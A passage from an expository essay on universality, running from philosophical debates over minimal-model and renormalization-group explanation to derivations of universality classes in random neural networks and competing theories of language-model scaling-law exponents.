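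3. Coarse-graining a whole space of possible systems, and finding which ones reach the same fixed point, answers all three questions.
4. So a minimal model explains because someone has shown that the details it gets wrong are irrelevant.

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that membership in a universality class is symmetric. If sharing a class with carbon dioxide lets the Ising model explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the Ising model, but scientists don't explain simple models by citing complicated real substances. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of Batterman and Rice, replies that they aim to explain the pattern across many systems, and that the model by itself doesn't explain any one fluid. This avoids the problem but reduces the model's role, because the proof that the details are irrelevant does the explaining and the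 model is mainly a convenient place to do the calculation.

Lange also argues that the proposal turns into the view it was supposed to replace, because flowing to the same fixed point is something the model and the fluid have in common. The defense of Batterman and Rice is that this may count as a common feature, but it explains only when combined with an account of how coarse-graining removes irrelevant details. Batterman similarly replies that anyone who cites dimension and symmetry still has to say why those are the features that matter. Much of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as a common features account, since both sides can accept the same calculation.

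Lange also asks why an explanation has to settle every further question it raises, and this objection is harder to answer. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, it does so whether or not anyone can say why the fluid has that symmetry. Defenders reply that without the renormalization group proof, the match between a lattice gas and a real fluid might be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust the model. This is a good reason to want the proof before relying on the model, but it concerns evidence, and Sober distinguishes evidence that a claim is true from an explanation of why it is true. Lange could accept that physicists need the proof and still deny that every explanation of a particular fluid's behavior has to include it.

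### Whether the explanation is causal

An explanation can leave out microscopic detail and still be causal. An economist, for example, can explain a price rise causally without describing every buyer's brain. Batterman argued that renormalization group explanations of universality are not causal, because a causal explanation must describe the mechanism in full and the renormalization group deliberately leaves most of it out. Reutlinger (2014), in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, agrees that these explanations are not causal but rejects the premise that a causal explanation must describe the full mechanism.

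Reutlinger offers a different argument for the same conclusion:

1. An explanation is noncausal if some noncausal element in it secures its success.
2. An explanation by the renormalization group has three elements: each system's Hamiltonian (a formula for its energy that specifies how its parts interact), the transformations that coarse-grain it, and the flow toward a fixed point.
3. The Hamiltonians carry causal information, but the question takes them for granted. It asks why two systems with *these* different interactions have the same exponent.
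4. The transformations and the flow do the explaining, and they are mathematical operations that don't represent causes.

The case for the last premise is that causation relates events, and causes usually come before their effects. The original and coarse-grained Hamiltonians describe the same fluid at the same time, so one doesn't come after the other.

Reutlinger adapts the argument from Lange's own work on mathematical explanation. In Lange's example, a father fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3, whatever caused him to try. Reutlinger acknowledges that the arithmetic could not have been otherwise, while coarse-graining applies to a fluid only under certain physical conditions. He argues that an explanation can be noncausal without being necessary in that strong sense.

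Another difficulty for Reutlinger's argument is that the steps of a calculation never cause one another, even in an ordinary causal explanation. Solving Newton's equations for two colliding balls also means turning one formula into another. Reutlinger would respond that Newton's equations represent a dependence between events and coarse-graining doesn't. But coarse-graining shows which changes to the interactions would alter the exponent, and on some theories that is the kind of information a causal explanation provides. His stronger point is that causal accounts usually explain why one system depends on only a few variables, and explaining why two systems with different mechanisms agree is a further challenge for them.

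Even if Reutlinger is right, the explanation still needs the microscopic facts. The flow starts from the Hamiltonians, and different Hamiltonians might lead to a different fixed point.

### Whether anyone needs to study the details

The best case for leaving the details unstudied is that doing so has worked in practice. Engineers use the standard equations of fluid flow for many kinds of liquid without modeling the molecules. Fisher notes that physicists could assign an order parameter to superfluid helium before they understood its microscopic behavior. They needed only to assume that a microscopic level existed and had certain general properties, such as a symmetry. A person who already knows a system's universality class can therefore explain its exponent while knowing very little about its parts.

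Someone still has to establish that the system belongs to the class, and Batterman's paper contains an accidental example of getting this wrong. Using exponents published in 1971, he puts superfluid helium in the same class as carbon dioxide and the three-dimensional Ising magnet, because their values of 0.359, 0.35 and 0.315 agree within experimental error. Helium's symmetry actually puts it in the XY class, which measurements at the time were too imprecise to distinguish from the Ising class. In a magnet, the symmetry depends on the crystal and the forces inside it, which determine whether the atoms can point in every direction or only up and down.

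Leaving out the details is also safe only near the critical point. Franklin points out that a microscopic account of the bubbles helps determine how near, because the differences between fluids return as the large bubbles disappear. The fixed point alone isn't enough to determine this, because how far away the differences return depends on how large they were to begin with.

The universality class also does not determine a fluid's critical temperature, which is 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide and 647 kelvin for water. Physicists can measure these temperatures without knowing anything about molecules. But to predict the critical temperature of an untested fluid, or to explain why water's is so much higher, they have to study the forces between the molecules.

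## Universality derived for idealized networks

Theorists have derived universality for certain neural networks from the rules that govern each neuron, much as physicists derive it for magnets from the interactions between spins. They had to simplify the networks to do this. Most of the derivations concern untrained networks with random weights. The main one that includes training covers only networks close to a solvable case.

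### Width and the Gaussian limit

In a fully connected network, every neuron takes in the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The signal that reaches neuron i in layer ℓ+1 is

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where n is the width, W_ij are the weights and b_i is a constant called the bias. The activation function σ is the nonlinear operation that turns a neuron's signal into its output. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance C_W/n, and the biases are Gaussian with variance C_b. If the network is wide enough, its signals are Gaussian whatever distribution the weights came from. The argument goes layer by layer:

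1. For a given input, the signals in the first layer are independent and share one distribution, because each neuron has its own weights.
2. Apart from the bias, a second-layer signal is a sum of n independent terms, each with a variance of order 1/n. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, provided the variances are finite.
3. Two second-layer neurons receive the same first-layer outputs but weight them independently, so their signals are uncorrelated. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the argument works again for the third layer, and so on.
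4. The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once, so the signals for all of them are jointly Gaussian.

A random function with this last property is a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero here, so its distribution is determined by its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the signals for inputs x and x′. Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, gives a short proof for Gaussian weights and notes that others have reached the same conclusion under various assumptions, including for more general architectures.

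A network doesn't have to be very wide to be close to the limit. Suppose that each weight is +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, and that the previous layer's outputs all have the same size. The weighted sum then has an excess kurtosis of −2/n, or −0.002 at width 1,000, so it would be very hard to distinguish from a Gaussian. The central limit theorem doesn't apply to the first layer, because its signals are sums over the input coordinates, whose number doesn't grow with the width. The first layer's weight distribution can therefore change the kernel, although the deeper signals are still Gaussian. If the weights had infinite variance, the sums would approach a Lévy stable distribution instead.

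This is universality in the strict sense, but networks in this limit can't learn features from the data. Hanin explains that training on a squared loss proceeds as if the network were replaced by its linear approximation at the start, so the initial kernel determines the whole course of training. Theorists can ignore the microstructure of such a network partly because training never creates any. Other ways of scaling the initial weights lead to infinitely wide networks that do learn features, but this simple Gaussian description doesn't cover them.

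### Depth and the choice of activation function

The activation function matters more than the distribution of the weights, and its effect builds up with depth. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Hanin, treat each layer as one round of coarse-graining. They average over the signals in all earlier layers and keep only the distribution of signals in the latest one. For a single input and infinite width, that distribution has one parameter, the variance K. (This K is unrelated to the coupling in the Ising model.) Each new layer changes it to

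$$K' = C_b + C_W\,\langle \sigma(z)^2\rangle_K$$

where the brackets denote an average over a Gaussian z with variance K.

The simplest case is the ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. It discards half of the distribution, so the average squared output is K/2. With no bias and C_W = 2.2, each layer multiplies the variance by 1.1, and after 100 layers it has grown about 14,000 times. With C_W = 1.8, it has shrunk to 0.003% of its starting value. Only C_W = 2 keeps the variance constant. Roberts and Yaida call a network critical if C_W and C_b are tuned so that small differences in the signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth. In renormalization-group terms, tuning makes these perturbations marginal, so their behavior depends on smaller terms.

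For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, a Taylor expansion at small z gives tanh² z ≈ z² − (2/3)z⁴. The Gaussian average of z⁴ is 3K², so with C_W = 1 and no bias, the rule becomes K′ ≈ K − 2K². For sine, sin² z ≈ z² − z⁴/3, which gives K′ ≈ K − K². Taking reciprocals, each layer adds about 2 to 1/K for tanh and about 1 for sine.

| Activation function | Rule at criticality | Variance at a deep layer ℓ | Variance at layer 100 |
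|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | K′ = K − 2K² | 1/(2ℓ) | about 0.005 |
| sine | K′ = K − K² | 1/ℓ | about 0.010 |
| ReLU | K′ = K | constant | same as at layer 1 |

Tanh and sine both have exponent 1 but different coefficients, just as two magnets in one class have different amplitudes. ReLU belongs to another class, together with the "leaky" versions that let through a fraction of each negative signal. Roberts and Yaida also show that fewer Taylor coefficients of the activation function affect the variance in deeper layers. The leading term depends only on the first three derivatives at zero, so it is unaffected by the function's behavior at large z, where tanh levels off and sine oscillates.

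Theorists can derive the universality class from the formula for the activation function, without measuring any exponent. A smooth function is in the same class as tanh if it is zero at zero, has a nonzero slope there, and gives a negative coefficient for K². Functions that look alike can still behave differently. Softplus is a smoothed ReLU, but no choice of C_W and C_b makes it critical. GELU, another smoothed ReLU, has a critical point at a variance of about 3.56, but the point is only half stable because larger variances move toward it and smaller ones move away. Within the idealized theory, an activation function whose derivatives are balanced so that the K² term vanishes can also give a variance that decays as 1/√ℓ rather than 1/ℓ.

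The same analysis describes how the signals for two inputs become more alike with depth. In a critical ReLU network, the angle between the signals for two inputs of equal length shrinks as 3π/ℓ at layer ℓ, so even perpendicular inputs are about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers. One minus the correlation between the signals falls as 1/ℓ². For nearby inputs in tanh's class, Hanin gives a rate of 1/ℓ.

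In networks of finite width, adding layers moves the distribution of signals away from the Gaussian limit. The variance in each layer differs slightly from one random network to the next, and these fluctuations accumulate with depth. Roberts and Yaida call the interactions between neurons "relevant", meaning that they grow as layers are added. Hanin proves that, to leading order, the departure from a Gaussian depends on depth and width only through the ratio L/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the width. The excess kurtosis of a signal is approximately 2L/n for every function in tanh's class, while for ReLU the leading term is 15L/n. In a network of 50 layers and width 1,000, the excess kurtosis is about 0.1 for tanh and, with higher-order terms included, about 0.85 for ReLU.

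Some features of a class are therefore more universal than others. The coefficient 2 in 2L/n is the same throughout tanh's class, while the 15 changes if the ReLU is made leaky. Hanin says that even the correct definition of universality for random networks is not fully understood, and offers the two classes as examples that still lack a general definition.

### Absorbing states and avalanches

These classes come from the theory of wide, fully connected networks. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) compared random networks with physical systems that undergo absorbing phase transitions. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as an epidemic with no remaining cases. In a network, if two inputs produce identical signals in one layer, their signals stay identical in every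 later layer. C_W and C_b determine whether the signals for different inputs merge as they pass through the layers or stay apart, and the critical networks lie on the boundary between these two cases.

Tamai and colleagues tracked one minus the correlation between two signals. This quantity decays as 1/ℓ at the boundary in fully connected networks with tanh-like activation functions, which matches the mean-field result for absorbing transitions. The curves for several activation functions fell on a single curve after each was rescaled by its own constants.

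The simulated curves for convolutional networks instead matched directed percolation, the standard model of activity that spreads at random to neighboring sites and can die out. Between layers 10 and 100, the difference between two signals should fall by a factor of 10 in a fully connected network, but only by a factor of about 2.8 in a two-dimensional convolutional network and 1.4 in a one-dimensional one. The range of the interactions matters, as it does in magnets. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighborhood, so local fluctuations persist. With infinitely many channels (parallel sets of filters), the fluctuations average out and the mean-field exponents return.

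The evidence for the convolutional networks is numerical. Tamai and colleagues chose the critical weight variance that made the curves coincide, and the one-dimensional curves still showed some tilt. But if their conclusion is right, architecture changes the universality class even before training begins.

They also found that the constants removed by rescaling matter in practice. One of these constants, multiplied by the depth, affects how well a very wide critical network trains. If the product is too small, the network barely distinguishes its inputs and learns slowly. If it is too large, the network treats all distinct inputs as equally unrelated and generalizes badly. The universality class does not determine this constant, so knowing the class would not help an engineer choose the depth.

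Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, studies another quantity. At finite width, the variance of a signal fluctuates from layer to layer. An avalanche is a run of layers in which it stays above a small threshold. The avalanche's duration is the number of layers, and its size is the sum of the variances over them. At criticality both follow power laws, and the activation function near zero selects the exponents:

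- If σ² has a term proportional to z, the noise is proportional to the square root of the variance. The frequency of avalanches then falls as size to the power −3/2 and as duration to the power −2, as in mean-field directed percolation.
- If σ² has no such term, the noise is proportional to the variance itself, so the logarithm of the variance wanders like a particle in Brownian motion. The powers are −4/3 for size and −3/2 for duration.

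The Taylor series of tanh²(z) starts with z², so tanh should be in the Brownian class. Earlier simulations of tanh networks gave 1.33 and 1.53, close to the predicted 4/3 and 3/2.

Ghavasieh tested the theory on two activation functions built for the purpose, simulating the rule for the variance at width 1,000 over 200 million steps. Both sets of exponents matched the predictions. For the function in the directed-percolation class, however, the noise has the required form only while the variance is below about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so practical networks may never show this behavior.

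A tanh network thus has mean-field exponents when we measure the difference between two signals and Brownian exponents when we measure the size of avalanches. Similarly, sums and maxima of the same random variables can fall into different universality classes.

### A renormalization group for learning

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) derives results about how a wide network improves with data, which none of the exponents above describes. The network is trained on P examples to minimize the squared error, with random noise added at each step and a penalty on large weights, until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The noise strength, κ, also controls how closely the network fits its data.

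The derivation uses the modes of the kernel as the counterpart of distance in a magnet. These modes are fixed patterns, and any function the network can represent is a sum of them, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Pattern k has an eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how strongly the untrained network tends to produce it. For many real datasets these eigenvalues fall as a power law, λ_k ∝ k^{−(1+α)}, where α is not the exponent in the loss law. Patterns with high k correspond to fine detail.

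In the Gaussian limit, the trained network reproduces on average a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P) of pattern k in the function it is learning. The fraction is one half when λ_k equals κ/P. If the constant in the power law is 1, this happens at

$$k_P = \left(\frac{P}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

One of their simulations has P = 1,000, κ ≈ 3.98 and α = 0.2, which puts the threshold at pattern 100. By the Gaussian formula, such a network learns 94% of pattern 10, half of pattern 100 and 6% of pattern 1,000. Doubling the data moves the threshold to about pattern 178.

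Each round of coarse-graining averages over the patterns with the highest k, then relabels the rest to fill the original range. The rounds stop at k_P, which separates the patterns the network can learn from the higher-k patterns it can't.

In the Gaussian limit, the patterns don't affect one another. Finite width couples them, as does adding a fourth-power term to the squared-error loss. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent both effects by the same interaction, with strength U. While each perturbation near a fixed point in a magnet has one growth rate, U has a range of them, which they call a scaling interval. This is because the interaction links patterns at all values of k at once, and some of its effects grow more slowly than others under rescaling.

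If the squared strength of pattern k in the target falls as k^{−(1+β)}, where this β is also new, the interval for U runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. In the most fully treated case, β equals 1 + α, so α = 0.2 gives an interval from 1.4 to 2.4. U is relevant because the whole interval is positive.

Two models that differ only in U become more alike as the dataset grows, and both approach the Gaussian process, even though a relevant perturbation like U would normally spoil universality. Coarse-graining starts at the highest pattern and stops at k_P. Because k_P rises with the dataset size P, more data means less coarse-graining, so U grows less. In a magnet, by contrast, the differences between materials fade because coarse-graining continues for longer.

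The convergence can be very slow. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values Peraza Coppola and colleagues used in their simulations, the formulas imply that the largest correction to the loss shrinks relative to the loss as P^(−1/6), so a thousand times more data would reduce this ratio by a factor of only about 3. They acknowledge that such corrections may cause significant deviations from the Gaussian law at any realistic amount of data.

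Even with this kind of universality, two architectures could both approach a Gaussian process but improve at different rates. The Gaussian limit removes the effect of U, but the exponents of the learning curve still depend on α and β, and α depends on the architecture as well as the data. The theory also lacks an ordinary fixed point like the one that gives three-dimensional magnets their exponents, because its flow equations change as the coarse-graining proceeds.

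The approach may help explain hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers choose settings such as the learning rate on a small model and adapt them for a large one. If two systems of different size lie on the same renormalization trajectory, one is a coarse-grained version of the other, and the flow equations give the conversion between their settings.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested this by going from 1,000 training examples to 500. The errors grew when they left κ and U unchanged. When they used the values from the flow equations, the average error in each of the first 500 patterns, divided by the square root of the number of examples, matched that of the larger system. Without the interaction, the conversion would halve κ, keeping P/κ constant. They describe the test as artificial because keeping the same performance with half the data relied heavily on strong regularization. They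 leave transfer between networks of different widths to future work.

Strong regularization also limits the rest of the theory. It allows an average over individual datasets to be replaced with a simpler one, which gives the same prediction for training and test error. The theory also assumes that U is small, so it may not apply to networks whose features change substantially during training.

*When Does Learning Renormalize?* (Zhang, 2025) aims to cover a wider range of trained networks and lists four conditions under which coarse-grained training dynamics must follow a power law. Three require limited influence between distant parts of the network and stable training. The fourth requires the coupling between two groups of modes to depend only on the ratio of their eigenvalues. This comes close to assuming no preferred scale, and Zhang treats it as an idealization that real networks may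 approach, not as something to verify directly. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang doesn't claim that all deep learning systems meet them.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to coarse-grain. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write that machine learning lacks a precise notion of scale, "let alone a canonical" one. Choosing width or depth as the scale leads to different conclusions, since a random tanh network moves toward the Gaussian limit as its width grows and away from it as its depth grows.

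## What sets the exponents of scaling laws

Two theories from 2026 try to predict the scaling exponents of language models, as physicists can for the critical exponents of magnets. Both use the term "universality class", but they differ on what the exponents depend on. In one theory, the exponent for training data comes from the text, so it should vary between datasets but not between network designs. In the other, the exponents come from components that all current language models share, and changing the text alters only the coefficients.

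### An exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of the text. They consider a model large enough, and trained long enough, that only the number of training tokens, D, limits its performance.

The first property is how much additional context helps. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that knows the previous n tokens. It falls toward a limit H_∞ as n grows:

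$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The second property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one can compare how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would appear there by chance. The differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues find that this value falls roughly as n^{−β}, where β is not the exponent in the loss law. The derivation then has four steps:

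1. A model learns about correlations only from its training text. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of order 1/√D, by the central limit theorem.
2. The strongest correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^{−β} is larger than this noise, which takes about n^{2β} tokens of text.
3. With D tokens, the model can therefore use context only up to a distance n* that grows as D^{1/(2β)}.
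4. If the model makes good use of all the context within that distance, its loss is close to H_{n*}.

Substituting n* into the formula for H_n gives

$$L(D) - H_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Doubling the usable context lowers the loss above H_∞ by 20% and takes 2^{1.76}, or about 3.4, times as much text. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185, with a standard error of 0.013. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141, with a standard error of 0.025. Neither prediction uses parameters fitted to the scaling curve.

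The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so nobody can obtain H_n by counting. To estimate γ, Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained models, which are upper bounds on H_n and approach it as the training set grows. Because this estimate could depend on the network as well as the text, they compared several kinds of model. The limiting curves agreed across GPT-2-style transformers with two ways of encoding position, a LLaMA-style transformer, the state-space model Mamba, and an infini-gram model, which relies on counts of matching passages of any length. However, they tested the scaling exponent itself only on transformers.

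The predictions did well in those tests. On WikiText, the 95% interval for the measured exponent was 0.147 to 0.161, inside the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166. On TinyStories, the predicted range was 0.172 to 0.198. The measured interval was 0.177 to 0.195 when the fit included the five smallest datasets, but it fell to 0.149 to 0.175 when the fit included twelve, which barely overlaps the predicted range. Some drift is expected because the usable context eventually approaches the maximum length the model can read.

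A second test checks the mechanism more directly. The n-gram loss L_n is the loss on tokens for which the model can see exactly n earlier ones. When L_n is plotted against D, the curves for larger n need more data before they bend downward. According to the theory, plotting n^γ L_n against D/n^{2β} should put all the curves on one. The curves did collapse for GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the collapse became visibly worse when β moved outside its measured error range. This is better evidence than the match in the exponent alone, because many pairs of γ and β have the same ratio. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, however, the curves collapsed best with β near 0.65, which would imply a scaling exponent of 0.25, although the model's actual exponent was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

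Architecture enters the theory at the fourth step. If the loss from poor use of the available context shrinks as D^{−δ}, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). When δ is larger, the network learns short-range structure quickly and the text sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues define their universality class as the architectures for which δ is larger. They estimated δ for a GPT-2-style model at every n up to 12 and always found it larger than 0.185. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fall outside the class and have worse exponents, and they suggest that state-space models and convolutional networks may belong to it. Nobody has derived δ from a network's design, so experimenters still have to train a network to find out whether it belongs.

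The experiments are also small by current standards. With the largest datasets, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. On WikiText, the correlations follow the fitted power law only up to a distance of about 32 tokens and then fall at a different rate. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. It is an open question whether usable context still limits their loss.

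### Exponents from softmax, superposition and averaging

Liu and Gore attribute the exponents to three mechanisms that operate in any current language model. In their account, the loss above a floor L_0 is the sum of three penalties:

$$L - L_0 = c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3} + c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1}$$

Here m is the width, ℓ is the depth, and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The training text, the optimizer and architectural details can change the coefficients, but the exponents stay at 1/3, 1 and 1.

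The exponent for training time comes from the last operation in the network. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores y into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

To make one token nearly certain, a model has to give it a much larger score than the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that widening this gap gets slower and slower. Let s be the typical size of the scores, and suppose the correct distributions are peaked, so that the ideal s is much larger than the current one.

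1. The loss is proportional to 1/s. Liu and colleagues derive this from an expansion that physicists use for systems at low temperature, but a rough argument gives the same answer. The model is seriously unsure only when its top two scores are within about 1 of each other, and the share of inputs for which this happens shrinks as 1/s.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to s is therefore proportional to 1/s².
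3. Gradient descent changes s at a rate proportional to the slope, so ds/dτ is also proportional to 1/s².
4. It follows that s³ grows in proportion to τ. The scores grow as τ^{1/3}, and the loss falls as τ^{−1/3}.

These steps don't depend on how often different words occur. Liu and colleagues trained one-layer networks with 128 possible outputs and varied the sharpness of the correct distributions a thousandfold. The loss fell almost exponentially when the distributions were flat and followed a power law with an exponent near 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. They found the same exponent with power-law data, with more layers, and in a handwritten-digit classifier.

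Next-token distributions seem peaked enough for the argument to apply. But in Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss continued to fall as τ^{−1/3}. The derivation needs the scores to keep growing, so it accounts for only part of the loss curve. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to a rotation of the weights. Rotation also produced the 1/3 law in some of their small networks, but they acknowledge that they cannot derive the exponent in that case.

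The width exponent comes from superposition. In a space of m dimensions, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, each feature interferes with the others by about this amount, and the resulting loss is proportional to 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. When they prevented superposition, the network kept roughly the m most common features and dropped the rest, so its loss was the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^{−a}, that total falls as m^{−(a−1)}, so a = 1.2 gives an exponent of only 0.2.

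With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws. Four families of open language models also showed strong superposition and an exponent near 1. The exponent still depends on the data if the frequencies fall steeply enough, because rare features that the network stores poorly then dominate the loss. In that case the exponent becomes 2(a − 1), which is greater than 1 once a exceeds 1.5. Word frequencies in natural language fall roughly as 1/i, so a is about 1, well below 1.5.

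*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network could use its layers. Successive layers might build increasingly abstract descriptions, in which case the depth exponent would probably depend on the structure of the data. They might take small steps along a smooth path, which would eventually give an exponent of 3. Or many layers might make similar corrections with independent errors that partly cancel, so that the average squared error of ℓ such layers falls as 1/ℓ.

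Their measurements favor averaging. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. Successive changes were barely correlated, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Liu and colleagues don't explain why training makes the layers so similar. A follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), looks for the cause in the attention operation. It notes that in an existing theory of simplified, linear attention, a power law in depth comes from a power law in the data. If the nonlinearity does not remove that dependence, the depth exponent would vary with the text.

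### From three exponents to model size and compute

The exponents for model size and compute follow from these three. With the number of parameters, N ≈ 12m²ℓ, held fixed, the width and depth penalties have the smallest sum when

$$\frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion to each other, each as N^{1/3}. Both penalties then shrink as N^{−1/3}, so the exponent for model size is 1/3.

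If every training step uses new text, and the batch size and learning rate stay the same, the number of training tokens is proportional to training time. The data exponent is then also 1/3:

$$L - L_0 = c_N\,N^{-1/3} + c_D\,D^{-1/3}$$

For a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, the sum is smallest when the two penalties are equal, so N and D both grow as C^{1/2}. The loss above the floor then falls as C^{−1/6}, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

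Liu and Gore compared these predictions with three families of transformers. Pythia has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Chinchilla is the set of runs from which Hoffmann and colleagues derived the standard loss law, and Farseer is a set of 404 runs. The main fits held the exponents at their predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. The table shows the results of fits that let the exponents vary too.

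| Models | Penalty | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

These exponents are close to the predictions, given that the theory fixes every exponent in advance. Two are slightly outside the errors. The width exponent for Chinchilla is about two standard errors below the predicted 1, and the size exponent for Farseer is about three below the predicted 1/3. The depth exponent is too uncertain to rule out much besides 3. The best model size grew with compute as C^{0.51} for Chinchilla and C^{0.52} for Farseer, against a prediction of C^{0.5}. The loss at those sizes fitted a curve with its exponent fixed at 1/6.

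The quoted errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for the choice of which runs to include. Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, reasoning that undertrained models do not yet follow the power law. An earlier fit to about 200 Chinchilla runs, in the paper on depth, gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34 ± 0.01, and a width exponent of 0.98 instead of 0.87. The Pythia fit for width and depth uses only six models to determine two coefficients and a floor.

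As the theory allows, the coefficients vary between families. The best ratio of width to depth is about 64 for Chinchilla and 37 for Pythia. The best number of training tokens per parameter ranges from 21 for Farseer to 60 for Pythia, though the Pythia estimate is very uncertain. Developers need these numbers but can't get them from the universality class. The ratio of width to depth has a wide margin for error, though. For Chinchilla, any ratio from 20 to 180 keeps the loss above the floor within 5% of its minimum.

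All three families are ordinary transformers trained on large, general collections of text. The proposed exponents describe such models fairly well, but these fits hardly test the claim that the exponents would stay the same with other data or architectures. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, to change only the coefficients, though they also point to preliminary evidence that other universality classes exist.

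### How the assumed floor changes the exponent

The two theories seem to give data exponents for language that differ by a factor of about two. Part of such a gap can come from how each fit treated the loss floor, as with the early exponent for model size from Kaplan and colleagues.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in data lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.6. If the floor is E, the exponent is

$$\log_{10}\frac{3.0 - E}{2.6 - E}$$

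| Assumed floor | Exponent | Predicted loss after another tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 2.25 |
| 1.7 | 0.16 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| 2.25 | 0.33 | 2.41 |

Every row fits the same two measurements. A third measurement could tell the rows apart, because their predictions for the next tenfold increase differ by more than the roughly 0.02 variation from the random seed. In practice, researchers have to estimate the floor from a slight curvature in the data, and an error in the floor shifts the exponent.

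In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving out the floor when fitting six Pythia models reduced the size exponent by nearly half and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They warn that this omission can easily lead to an exponent less than half its proper value. Liu and colleagues say the same omission explains the low data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020.

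The warning also applies to the theory based on text statistics. Its formula describes the loss above the floor H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues tested it by fitting straight lines to the raw loss on logarithmic axes, which treats H_∞ as zero. They also estimated γ from raw losses, so subtracting a floor would raise both the predicted and the measured exponent, and the two might still agree. But 0.185 can't be compared with 1/3, because the first comes from a fit without a floor and the second from fits that subtract one. This difference alone could explain some of the gap between the theories.

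Even when the fit includes a floor, a dataset may not have a single exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size. The data exponents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, whereas a single formula fitted to all the runs gave 0.37. The separate fits had a much smaller error, as expected with so many more fitted parameters. The exponents also changed with the range of data used in the fit.

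### Power laws without power-law data

Most earlier explanations of scaling laws, including the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether this is necessary, using data that contain no power laws. They generated a random network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, then produced walks by moving repeatedly from the current node to a randomly chosen neighbor. Each node was a token, so a walk was a text in which the next token depended only on the current one. Correlations in such a walk fade exponentially.

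Two-layer transformers still followed power laws when they learned to predict these walks, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves with a floor, but the mean squared errors of those fits were about 7 times those of the power laws for model size and 24 times for data.

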